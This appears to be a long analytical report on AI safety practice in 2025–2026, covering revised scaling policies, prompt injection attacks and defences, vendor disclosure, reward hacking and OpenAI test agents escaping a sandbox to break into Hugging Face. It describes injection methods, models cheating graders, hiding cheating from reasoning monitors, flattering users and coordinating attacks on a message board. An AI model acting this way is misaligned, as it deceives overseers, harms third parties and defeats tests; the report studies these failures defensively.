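Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had prioritized competitiveness over safety, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. RAND researchers, for instance, had described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued in the policy that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

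The first reason partly reflects something Anthropic learned. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. That alone would justify more caution. Anthropic says it did add safeguards in such unclear cases, and Williams and Freund confirm that the rewrite weakened no existing safeguards. But the other two reasons concern governments, rivals and cost, so on Barkett and colleagues' test the revision counts mostly as a response to competition.

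Even so, Anthropic's decision to give up its pledge looks more like a knowing trade-off than the normalization that happened at NASA. Anthropic said that the industry as a whole might be running too great a risk, and that it could not remove that risk by stopping alone. It did not argue that past releases had proved the danger small. The trade-off depends on a prediction that less careful rivals would take over if Anthropic paused. Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before the prediction could be tested.

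In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but came to prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a pledge it would not keep. They point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly measures or a pause. That incentive could have produced normalization. If the evidence is unclear and one reading would halt the company's main project, staff may come to sincerely believe the other.

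A smaller revision is a better candidate for drift. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, which it put into effect for the first time that month. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees skilled enough to steal a model. The company explained in its changelog that few employees could carry out such a theft and that jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, were a likelier route to misuse. This argument may well be correct, but it is not a new finding. Internal emails could help show whether this was drift. If security staff had made the argument long before the deadline, the revision was probably a considered judgement, but if the argument first appeared when the company was struggling to comply, the revision would look more like NASA's treatment of the O-rings.

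Other revisions tightened the standards or had a plausible technical reason. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. In October 2024 it had extended one of the maximum intervals between full evaluations from three months to six, because constant testing left teams too little time to improve the tests.

### OpenAI slows down in 2026

The clearest example of a company responding to safety information came in August 2026, the month after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. Critical is the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework.

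OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did next. It stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also isolated risky work from the internet and extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. A company that cared only about keeping up with its rivals would not have chosen these delays, though OpenAI may have wanted to avoid a second embarrassing incident.

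In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but in August 2026 it was still promising to do so. The framework required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether a possible Critical rating triggers the rule and whether the new controls count as adequate. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that by 1 September OpenAI was planning a broad release, with the most powerful hacking tools limited to selected testers.

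Gallagher's homeowners also took more precautions after a flood, so OpenAI's tightening after an incident is less informative than whether it later reduces its monitoring without better test results to justify it.

### Making the test fairer

A full version of the test would have to allow for causes other than safety news and competition, such as regulation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. New models and safety findings appear so often that almost any revision will closely follow both, so timing alone will not identify the cause. The companies' stated reasons help, but companies choose which reasons to publish.

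Barkett and colleagues suggest adding the testimony of former employees, some of whom describe standards slipping as one release after another caused no visible harm. Such testimony comes closer to showing what people believed. Successive internal risk assessments of the same hazard would be better still. If the estimated risk fell while the test results stayed the same, that would be good evidence of normalization.

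Unlike with *Challenger*, researchers can score AI companies' policies now, before anyone knows which companies, if any, will have a catastrophe. This lets them avoid hindsight bias and avoid studying only failures. Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with such policies in early 2026. That is too few to estimate how often drift leads to disaster, but enough to see whether companies under similar competitive pressure relax their standards to the same degree.

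## Prompt injection: the record from deployed systems

The four explanations can be tested more directly against vendors' public warnings about prompt injection, the measured drawbacks of safeguards and the handling of researchers' reports than against vendors' safety policies.

### Why no complete fix is known

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a command, the visitor can type SQL that makes the database reveal or change its records. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

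Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the system to approve it. The developer regards the request for a score as an instruction and the CV as data, but the model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Marking the CV as data or training the model to prioritize the recruiter's words makes the attack less likely to work, but neither guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in the CV.

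Defences that depend on the model's own behaviour have failed against determined attackers. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites large-scale testing in which some attacks succeeded against every leading model.

The public acknowledgements go back at least a year. On 8 December 2025 David C wrote that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. OpenAI made a similar prediction on 22 December and added that agent mode in its Atlas browser gives attackers more to target. Poireault reported that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, who works with the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), was still calling it an "unresolved problem". OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest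 LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that in August OWASP advised developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to restrict what the model can do.

OpenAI still puts a lot of work into prevention. It trained a model to invent injections, let it try each one in a simulation of the browser agent, and rewarded it for successes. By December 2025 this had uncovered a new class of attacks, and OpenAI trained the agent to resist them and sent the update to all Atlas users. The company has an advantage over outside attackers because its attacking model can see the agent's private reasoning. But *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain only one attack, repeated many times.

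### Giving the agent fewer permissions

One form of containment is restricting what an agent is allowed to do. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how attackers tampered with a purchasing agent's memory so that it approved orders of up to $500,000 when its real limit was $10,000. The agent approved $5 million in fraudulent orders before anyone noticed. If the payment system had enforced the real limit, the attackers would have needed at least 500 orders to reach $5 million instead of ten, and staff would have had many more chances to notice.

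David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then open only files that the stranger could open. This would make agents less useful, because many people want an agent that can read a stranger's email and do something about it. OpenAI's "logged out mode", which Fortune (2025) described when Atlas launched that October, has a similar drawback. An agent without the user's logins can compare hotel prices but can't change the user's booking.

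Restricting an agent's tools can leave it almost as useful if the task needs only a few of them. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 defences, alone and in combination, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in simulated banking, travel and office work. Without defences, the agent completed 80% of ordinary tasks and 13.3% of attacks succeeded. With markers around untrusted text and a filter that removed unneeded tools, it completed 77.5% of tasks, a loss of one task out of 40, and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. The agent also used 40% less text because it had fewer tools to consider.

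One combination of four defences stopped every attack in the main test, but the agent completed only 5% of its ordinary tasks. This was mostly because the defences interfered with one another, for example when one rewrote or removed text that another needed to check. Repairs raised the completion rate to 35%. When Chen and colleagues designed attacks specifically for each combination, 8% succeeded against the four-part defence and 8% against the two-part one, so the four-part defence blocked no more of these attacks even though the agent completed fewer tasks with it.

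Filters that look for malicious text can, on their own, make an agent much less useful. In tests reported in *CounterSteer* (2026), none of 180 attacks on one model succeeded with a detector called PIGuard in place, but the detector reduced the agent's usefulness on ordinary tasks by 42%.

### Keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a more ambitious approach from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. CaMeL divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks that data against security rules before using a tool.

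Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a named colleague. An attacker who has edited the notes can corrupt the summary but cannot add a second recipient, because the plan was complete before any model read the notes.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues later found a larger loss in performance when they tested it with five models on professional tasks that required several agents to work together. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate security test, it cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

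Most of the lost tasks failed because the plan could not change. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch it, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan allowed for that. The few remaining attacks succeeded when one agent passed untrusted text to another as part of an instruction. Sending such text through a separate channel stopped all of these attacks but lowered performance by a further 3.2 points.

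Whether CaMeL is worth using depends on how often attackers try. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a month, each worth $2, and a successful attack costs $5,000. On the average figures, CaMeL would lose $432 of work a month and save $635 per attempted attack, so it would pay for itself if attackers tried about twice every three months. Without CaMeL, only 1.5% of attacks on Fable 5 succeeded, which reduces the saving to $75 per attempt. If CaMeL lowered Fable 5's task completion by 13.4 points, attackers would have to try nearly four times a month to justify using it. A more resistant model therefore makes containment look less worthwhile, at least until attackers adapt to that model.

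Simpler controls can fail when an attacker's request closely resembles the user's. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and raise a standing order for rent from 1,100 to 1,200. The notice also contains a planted instruction to redirect another standing order to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a safeguard that approves tools by name must allow both or neither. Even with a perfect list of the tools each task needs, such a safeguard would permit 99 of the 609 attacks in the test.

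Sharma and colleagues ran 97 ordinary tasks with and without each of five safeguards. They also counted the attacks that each safeguard would permit if the agent fell for them. In these results, Claude Sonnet 5 made the safeguards' decisions:

| Safeguard | How it decides | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attacks it would permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Sets limits on each tool and revises them as results come in | 87.6% | 87.6% | 5.6% |
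| Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Blocks actions that a classifier judges irreversible, destructive or out of bounds | 92.4% | 89.0% | 12.7% |
| Permission Assistant | Compares each action with the user's request | 85.6% | 74.2% | 4.1% |
| CaMeL | Fixes a plan and checks where data came from | 86.6% | 64.9% | 2.6% |
| AC4A | Sets permissions once, before the task starts | 85.6% | 50.5% | 7.6% |

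Preventing more legitimate work did not reliably make a defense more secure. AC4A prevented the most work but still permitted more attacks than CaMeL. CaMeL blocked even the correct rent increase, presumably because the new amount came from the landlord's notice, which it treated as untrusted. Progent allowed the increase but would also have let the agent set the rent to zero.

*INFUSE* (2026) contradicts this table's favourable result for Progent. It reports that Progent reduced the work agents completed by 64–75% on three of four models, and that neither Progent nor a safeguard modelled on CaMeL clearly lowered the success rate of attacks. The researchers had adapted both safeguards for command-line agents, and they limit their conclusion to those adaptations. Together, the results suggest that the amount of work lost depends heavily on how well a safeguard fits the product, so a vendor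 would have to test it on its own agent to know.

### Confirmations and sandboxes

Asking the user to approve risky actions seems to interfere little with ordinary tasks. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that show the user what an action will do. The agents completed all 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, with an average of three approval requests for every four tasks. However, the tests used software in place of human users. A simulated user that could be worn down always gave in when the number of requests was unlimited, and still gave in about half the time when the system limited it.

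Real users also tire of reviewing agents' requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of harm involving AI agents. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. OpenAI advises Atlas users to check each confirmation carefully, but these findings suggest that many won't.

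Vendors could ask users to approve only the riskiest actions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), this is the only kind of approval system that promises both strong security and few interruptions, and no product had adopted it. Anthropic's Auto mode comes close, because a classifier decides which actions to block. Auto mode reduces task completion by only 3.4 points, but it would let through nearly five times the share of attacks that CaMeL would.

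A sandbox limits the damage without relying on a person to approve the agent's actions. How much it hinders useful work depends on the job. An agent that writes software without internet access can't download a missing component, and each exception its owner makes gives an attacker another route. A badly configured sandbox may offer little protection while encouraging users to stop checking what the agent does. Even a good one protects only what lies outside it. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within the permitted workspace but did more there than anyone had asked.

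### What vendors do with reports

The security researcher Aonan Guan showed that text planted on the code-sharing site GitHub could make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal passwords and access keys. All three companies paid Guan for the findings, according to The Next Web. Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025, confirmed that the attack could steal sensitive keys, and raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 on a ten-point scale. It paid $100 and updated the security notes in its documentation. GitHub first dismissed the report as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", but paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid an undisclosed sum.

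None of the three published a security advisory or obtained a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Companies scan their software against this catalogue, so without an entry, a customer running an old version of one of these agents might never learn that it was exposed.

Vendors have some reasons to treat prompt injection differently from an ordinary bug. It comes from how the model behaves, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The Next Web also notes that the industry has no established procedure for disclosing such flaws. If every injection is an instance of one unsolved weakness, issuing an advisory for each could overwhelm customers with warnings. GitHub's first response and Google's list of "known issues" in Antigravity both fit this view.

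The argument is weaker when customers can protect themselves. A customer who hears about an attack on an old version can update it, remove its keys or stop using it on public projects. Vendors can also use the normal procedure when they want to. Flaws that researchers found in another Anthropic tool, which connects agents to code repositories, received three CVEs. OpenAI likewise published an example of an attack found in its own testing, though only after training its agent to resist it.

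Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, argues that patching individual prompts creates a false sense of security. As David C points out, an attacker can rephrase a blocked instruction in endless ways, so a patch against one wording leaves many others open. The research Zorz describes suggests that even a very large number of examples may not help much if they resemble one another.

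OpenAI would probably reply that it trains against whole classes of attack, and that making attacks harder is worthwhile even if some still work. Both positions can be right. A patch lowers the risk for people who keep their other safeguards, but it can raise the risk if a company gives its agent more access because of it. Release records would show which happens more often. A company that adds permissions after each patch without testing new kinds of attack would be making the mistake Bargury describes.

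### The missing incidents

On 3 August, OWASP (2026) published its latest list of the ten greatest risks to applications that use language models. Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk for the third year in a row. OWASP also looked at recorded incidents for the first time, and by that measure prompt injection would not have made the top ten.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection stayed first because the final ranking gave three quarters of the weight to a vote by practitioners and one quarter to the incidents.

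OWASP calls the gap a "defense effect", meaning that security teams fight prompt injection hard, so few successful attacks reach the public record. This is plausible, and it resembles what happened in Meyer's hurricane game, where players saw little reason to keep paying for protection that worked. But someone could explain away a low count for any risk that experts fear in the same way. To support the explanation, we would need evidence that well-defended companies suffer fewer attacks than poorly defended ones. The Next Web cites Zenity Labs research finding that most frameworks for building agents lack adequate guardrails. If so, many companies should have weak defences, and we would expect to find records of their incidents.

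Under-reporting could explain why they don't. OWASP counted entries in public databases, and the three vendors that paid Guan created no CVEs for the attacks, so an attack with a severity score of 9.4 has no entry in the main catalogue. Even with perfect reporting, these databases would be a poor guide to how often attacks occur, because a flaw may get one entry whether criminals exploit it once or ten thousand times. Some injections may also be recorded under another category. If planted text makes an agent leak customer records, an investigator may classify the incident as sensitive information disclosure, which ranks second on OWASP's list, without finding out how the leak began.

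It is also possible that practitioners overrate the threat. The opposite happened with misinformation (false or misleading output that somebody relies on), which ranked near the bottom of their vote but near the top of the incident record. Security specialists may find a clever attacker easier to imagine than a model that is simply wrong. But a count of incidents gives a stolen password the same weight as a $5 million fraud, and a rare failure can deserve first place if it does enough damage.

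Criminals seem to think prompt injection is worth trying. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack agents this way. The hidden text is evidence of attempts, but it doesn't show that any agent has paid.

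Under-reporting has the most direct support, because Guan's cases show how a serious flaw can stay out of the records OWASP used. But three vendors are too few to show how much of the gap under-reporting explains. Insurers' claims data or confidential reports from companies would help separate the explanations. If agents with few safeguards had many more losses than well-protected ones, OWASP would be right about the effect of defence. If neither group had many losses, the vote would look too pessimistic, at least about the present.

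### Which explanation fits

The best explanation for why prompt injection still happens at all is that it has no complete fix. It affects every major vendor, including those that spend heavily on prevention. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 four research teams hijacked AI agents within ten days, each in a different way but all through the same underlying flaw.

It does not explain how much risk remains, because containment works at least some of the time. The trade-off between security and usefulness explains this better. Anthropic's Auto mode preserves most of the agent's usefulness but leaves more attacks possible, while CaMeL makes the opposite trade. Vendors that want customers to use their agents for everyday work have reason to prefer the first approach. But Chen and colleagues cut successful attacks from 13.3% to 0.4% while losing only one task in 40,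 so a vendor can't assume that every effective restriction will make its agent much less useful.

The history of SQL injection suggests that technical limits alone don't explain why prompt injection goes unmitigated. Attackers had used SQL injection since the 1990s and programmers could prevent it, yet David C writes that few websites had dealt with it by the time attacks peaked around 2010. It took a decade of data leaks to produce better defaults. Developers could be just as slow to adopt a complete fix for prompt injection, if one is found.

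Externality best fits how vendors handled the reports. Customers would normally own the keys that Guan's attacks could steal, and they would bear much of the loss, whereas an advisory would have embarrassed the vendor. This gave vendors a motive for silence, but it doesn't prove that they stayed silent for that reason, since they also lacked an agreed procedure.

There is stronger evidence that users misjudge the risk than that vendors do. People who approve requests out of habit are not weighing the risks, even if stopping to weigh each one would mean hundreds of interruptions. It is unclear from vendors' public warnings whether vendors underestimate how often attackers will succeed or have come to accept the risk through normalization of deviance.

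## Reward hacking: the record from released models

Developers control the training that produces reward hacking, and some have published accounts of what their staff noticed and when. These accounts show more about how companies make decisions than the companies' public warnings about prompt injection do.

### How training rewards cheating

Developers train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. The grader may be a set of software tests, another AI model or a person. No grader checks everything, so the model gets full marks on some attempts without doing the task.

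Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts at a hard programming task. Cheating always passes the tests, while honest attempts pass 10% of the time. If the developer trains the model to imitate the attempts that passed, about 9% of those examples are cheats. If the model then cheats 9% of the time, the same process raises that share to about 50% in the second round and 91% in the third. Each round multiplies the odds of cheating by ten, the ratio of the two pass rates.

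A grader that catches 95% of cheats reverses the trend. Cheats then pass half as often as honest attempts, so the odds of cheating halve each round. But on a harder task, where honest attempts pass only 2% of the time, the odds grow 2.5-fold each round with the same grader. On an impossible task, every attempt that passes is a cheat. Better graders therefore reduce reward hacking but don't end it, because developers give more capable models harder tasks.

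OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, describes models being rewarded for cheating during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned the reward. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says the scale of training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. When it later reviewed the models' written reasoning, it found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the break-in.

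Cheating can also be hard to define. An agent that finds existing code instead of writing its own may save a customer money, but the same behaviour defeats the purpose of a test of programming ability. Punishing every shortcut would make the agent less useful.

In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for writing plans to cheat in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing them down. Developers who use a model's reasoning to detect cheating therefore have to be careful about penalising the model for what they find there.

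### What developers knew

Reward hacking has been a problem for at least a decade. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent in a boat-racing game that kept circling to collect points instead of finishing the race. By early 2025, developers were reporting similar behaviour in products they sold.

Anthropic disclosed reward hacking in February 2025 in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model). The model sometimes wrote code that produced the answers a test expected without solving the problem. An automated classifier had flagged this during training, but staff did not properly follow up because the flagged cases were a small share of the total. After more human testing, Anthropic added partial mitigations before release. Dismissing a hazard because it is rare resembles the threshold rule in Kunreuther's studies of homeowners. This rule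 is particularly poor during training, because a cheat that starts in 1% of cases may become more common.

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks. On a larger and more varied set of software tasks, the rate was below 1%. METR thought the gap arose partly because o3 could see how the research tasks were scored. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour followed the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten, so it probably had not misunderstood the task. On the task where METR tried telling o3 not to cheat, the instruction did little to stop it.

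Later tests found the same failure in newer models. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report, puts the failure in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take eight hours or more. It also mentions an Anthropic system card that described an agent widening a margin of error to make a cheated result "look plausible". The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them. The institute had not prompted any model to cheat. It treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor it used may have missed cases.

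Leading developers have known since early 2025 that their models cheat. They had less basis for predicting how often this would happen in ordinary use, because o3's rate of cheating differed more than thirtyfold between METR's two sets of tasks.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and an AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. The complaints are unverified, and users can't report cheating they never discover, so the count doesn't establish how common reward hacking is. The complaints do show that some customers notice reward hacking, which gives developers a commercial reason to reduce it.

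### Mitigations and their costs

In May 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks that especially encouraged them. The improvement took about three months, which suggests that much of the earlier cheating was avoidable.

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what happens when training rewards cheating. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time.

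The researchers then changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated on the vulnerable tasks more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers attribute this drop to the model no longer learning to do something forbidden when it cheats, which makes the cheating less likely to lead to other misbehaviour. Anthropic said it had begun using this method to train Claude.

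The method takes almost no work to adopt, because it changes only a few lines of instructions. But it limits the harm from reward hacking without preventing the cheating itself, so giving customers working code still requires better graders. The experiment also can't show how common the wider misbehaviour is in ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately taught the model about cheating.

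OpenAI reports a much larger effect from the safeguards around its products. After the Hugging Face incident, it measured how often a model would break into computer systems outside its assigned task. In preliminary experiments, the model did this less than 1% as often with the instructions and software from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, as with the simpler instructions OpenAI uses to test research models.

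OpenAI ran the July tests without its usual safeguards to find out the most its models could do. This was a good reason, because a test with every safeguard on could underestimate what a model would do for someone who had removed them. But turning off the safeguards left OpenAI more dependent on the sandbox, so it needed stronger containment for these tests than for its products.

Other remedies would make agents less capable. OpenAI had trained the main model in the incident to be highly persistent, and found that models were more likely to take part in the misconduct the longer they worked on a task. A shorter time limit would have reduced the risk, but agents need persistence to finish difficult jobs. OpenAI could instead reward agents for reporting that a task is impossible, but it would need to know which tasks are impossible, or a model could earn rewards by giving up on solvable ones.

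Agents that work in teams need another kind of containment because they can pick up cheating from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

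In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A deployer that catches a cheat should therefore remove it from the team's shared record as well as reject it. Isolating the agents would be safer still, but then they could not build on one another's work.

### Gray Swan's comparison

If no useful fix existed, leading models should all cheat at fairly similar rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by a company that tests AI models for safety, found very large differences. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further results:

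| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

These results are strong evidence that reward hacking can be reduced. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Both models come from Google, so a lack of talent or money there is a poor explanation for the higher figure.

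The gap may exist because Google learned how to reduce cheating only after it trained the older model. That could explain why Google released the model without a fix, but not a decision to leave it unchanged now. The fix may also cost too much for Flash, Google's line of faster and cheaper models, or work less well on it. Google's records of what it changed between the two models, and what the same changes would cost for Flash, would help distinguish these explanations.

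The ranking is less reliable than the spread. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An interval this wide makes small differences between neighbouring models uncertain, but it cannot explain the difference between 4.1% and 62.8%.

Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The agent achieved its goal by doing damage, but it didn't necessarily deceive a grader. So a developer could improve its score by making agents more careful with other people's files, without making them more honest about test results.

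Reward hacking can also be hard to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting it. Efroni builds known loopholes into tasks so that software can tell when a model uses one. This test reliably detects the use of those loopholes, but a model may find others that nobody planted.

A low score also does not guarantee safe behaviour outside the test. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, but a model may still behave better when it detects signs of a test. Vaid found that agents that seldom cheat alone can cheat often in a team. The rate of cheating also does not measure the size of the harm. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the consequences could grow with a model's abilities even if it cheats no more often.

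Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The company says it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and it publishes the data. It would still be worth repeating the comparison with another organisation's scenarios, especially since OpenAI's models came out best.

The order changes for other failures. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on prompt injection. This counts against the idea that some companies are careful and others careless. Companies may prioritize different failures, or may have found better solutions to some than to others.

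### The flattering GPT-4o update

Users can also be graders, and they may reward a model for telling them what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI explained the decision a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

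Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI chose the good measurements over the testers' unease and released the update. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later described the release as "the wrong call".

This decision was harder to make at the time than it looks in hindsight. Testers may often find a new model slightly odd, and a company that held back every such model would release very few. To judge whether OpenAI ignored a useful warning, we would need to know how often testers had been uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well.

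Failing to test for flattery was a clearer mistake, because OpenAI already knew about the risk. It had rewarded the model for approval and then treated further approval as evidence that the model was good. A separate test for flattery could have shown that approval was no longer a reliable sign of quality. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add such tests and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when other measurements looked good.

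OpenAI had no technical need to release the update, because it still had the previous version. Customer pressure would not necessarily have prevented the release either. Customers soon notice when a program doesn't work, but they may enjoy flattery and keep using a product that provides it. When customers misjudge what is good for them, a company can lose money by fixing the problem, at least for a while.

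### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to see whether its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent ran in a sandbox without direct access to the internet, but the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a general way to get a passing score.

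The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents already had a way to produce the required answers, but in their reasoning they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. This suggests that if an agent cannot pass honestly, a stricter grader that checks its methods may lead it to attack the check.

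OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions to the tasks. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions would do little to stop agents that were trying to understand the scorer. Both accounts identify impossible tasks as a major cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. ExploitGym had said that some tasks might be impossible.

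OpenAI's own account shows that staff had several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to get around internet restrictions during training and began leaving one another notes | OpenAI mentions no response at the time |
| About 26 May | Gained forbidden internet access | An internal team saw an agent use the message board and saw cases of forbidden access |
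| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal service that supplied software to agents | An alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover, closed the known routes and let cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8–13 July | Started a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
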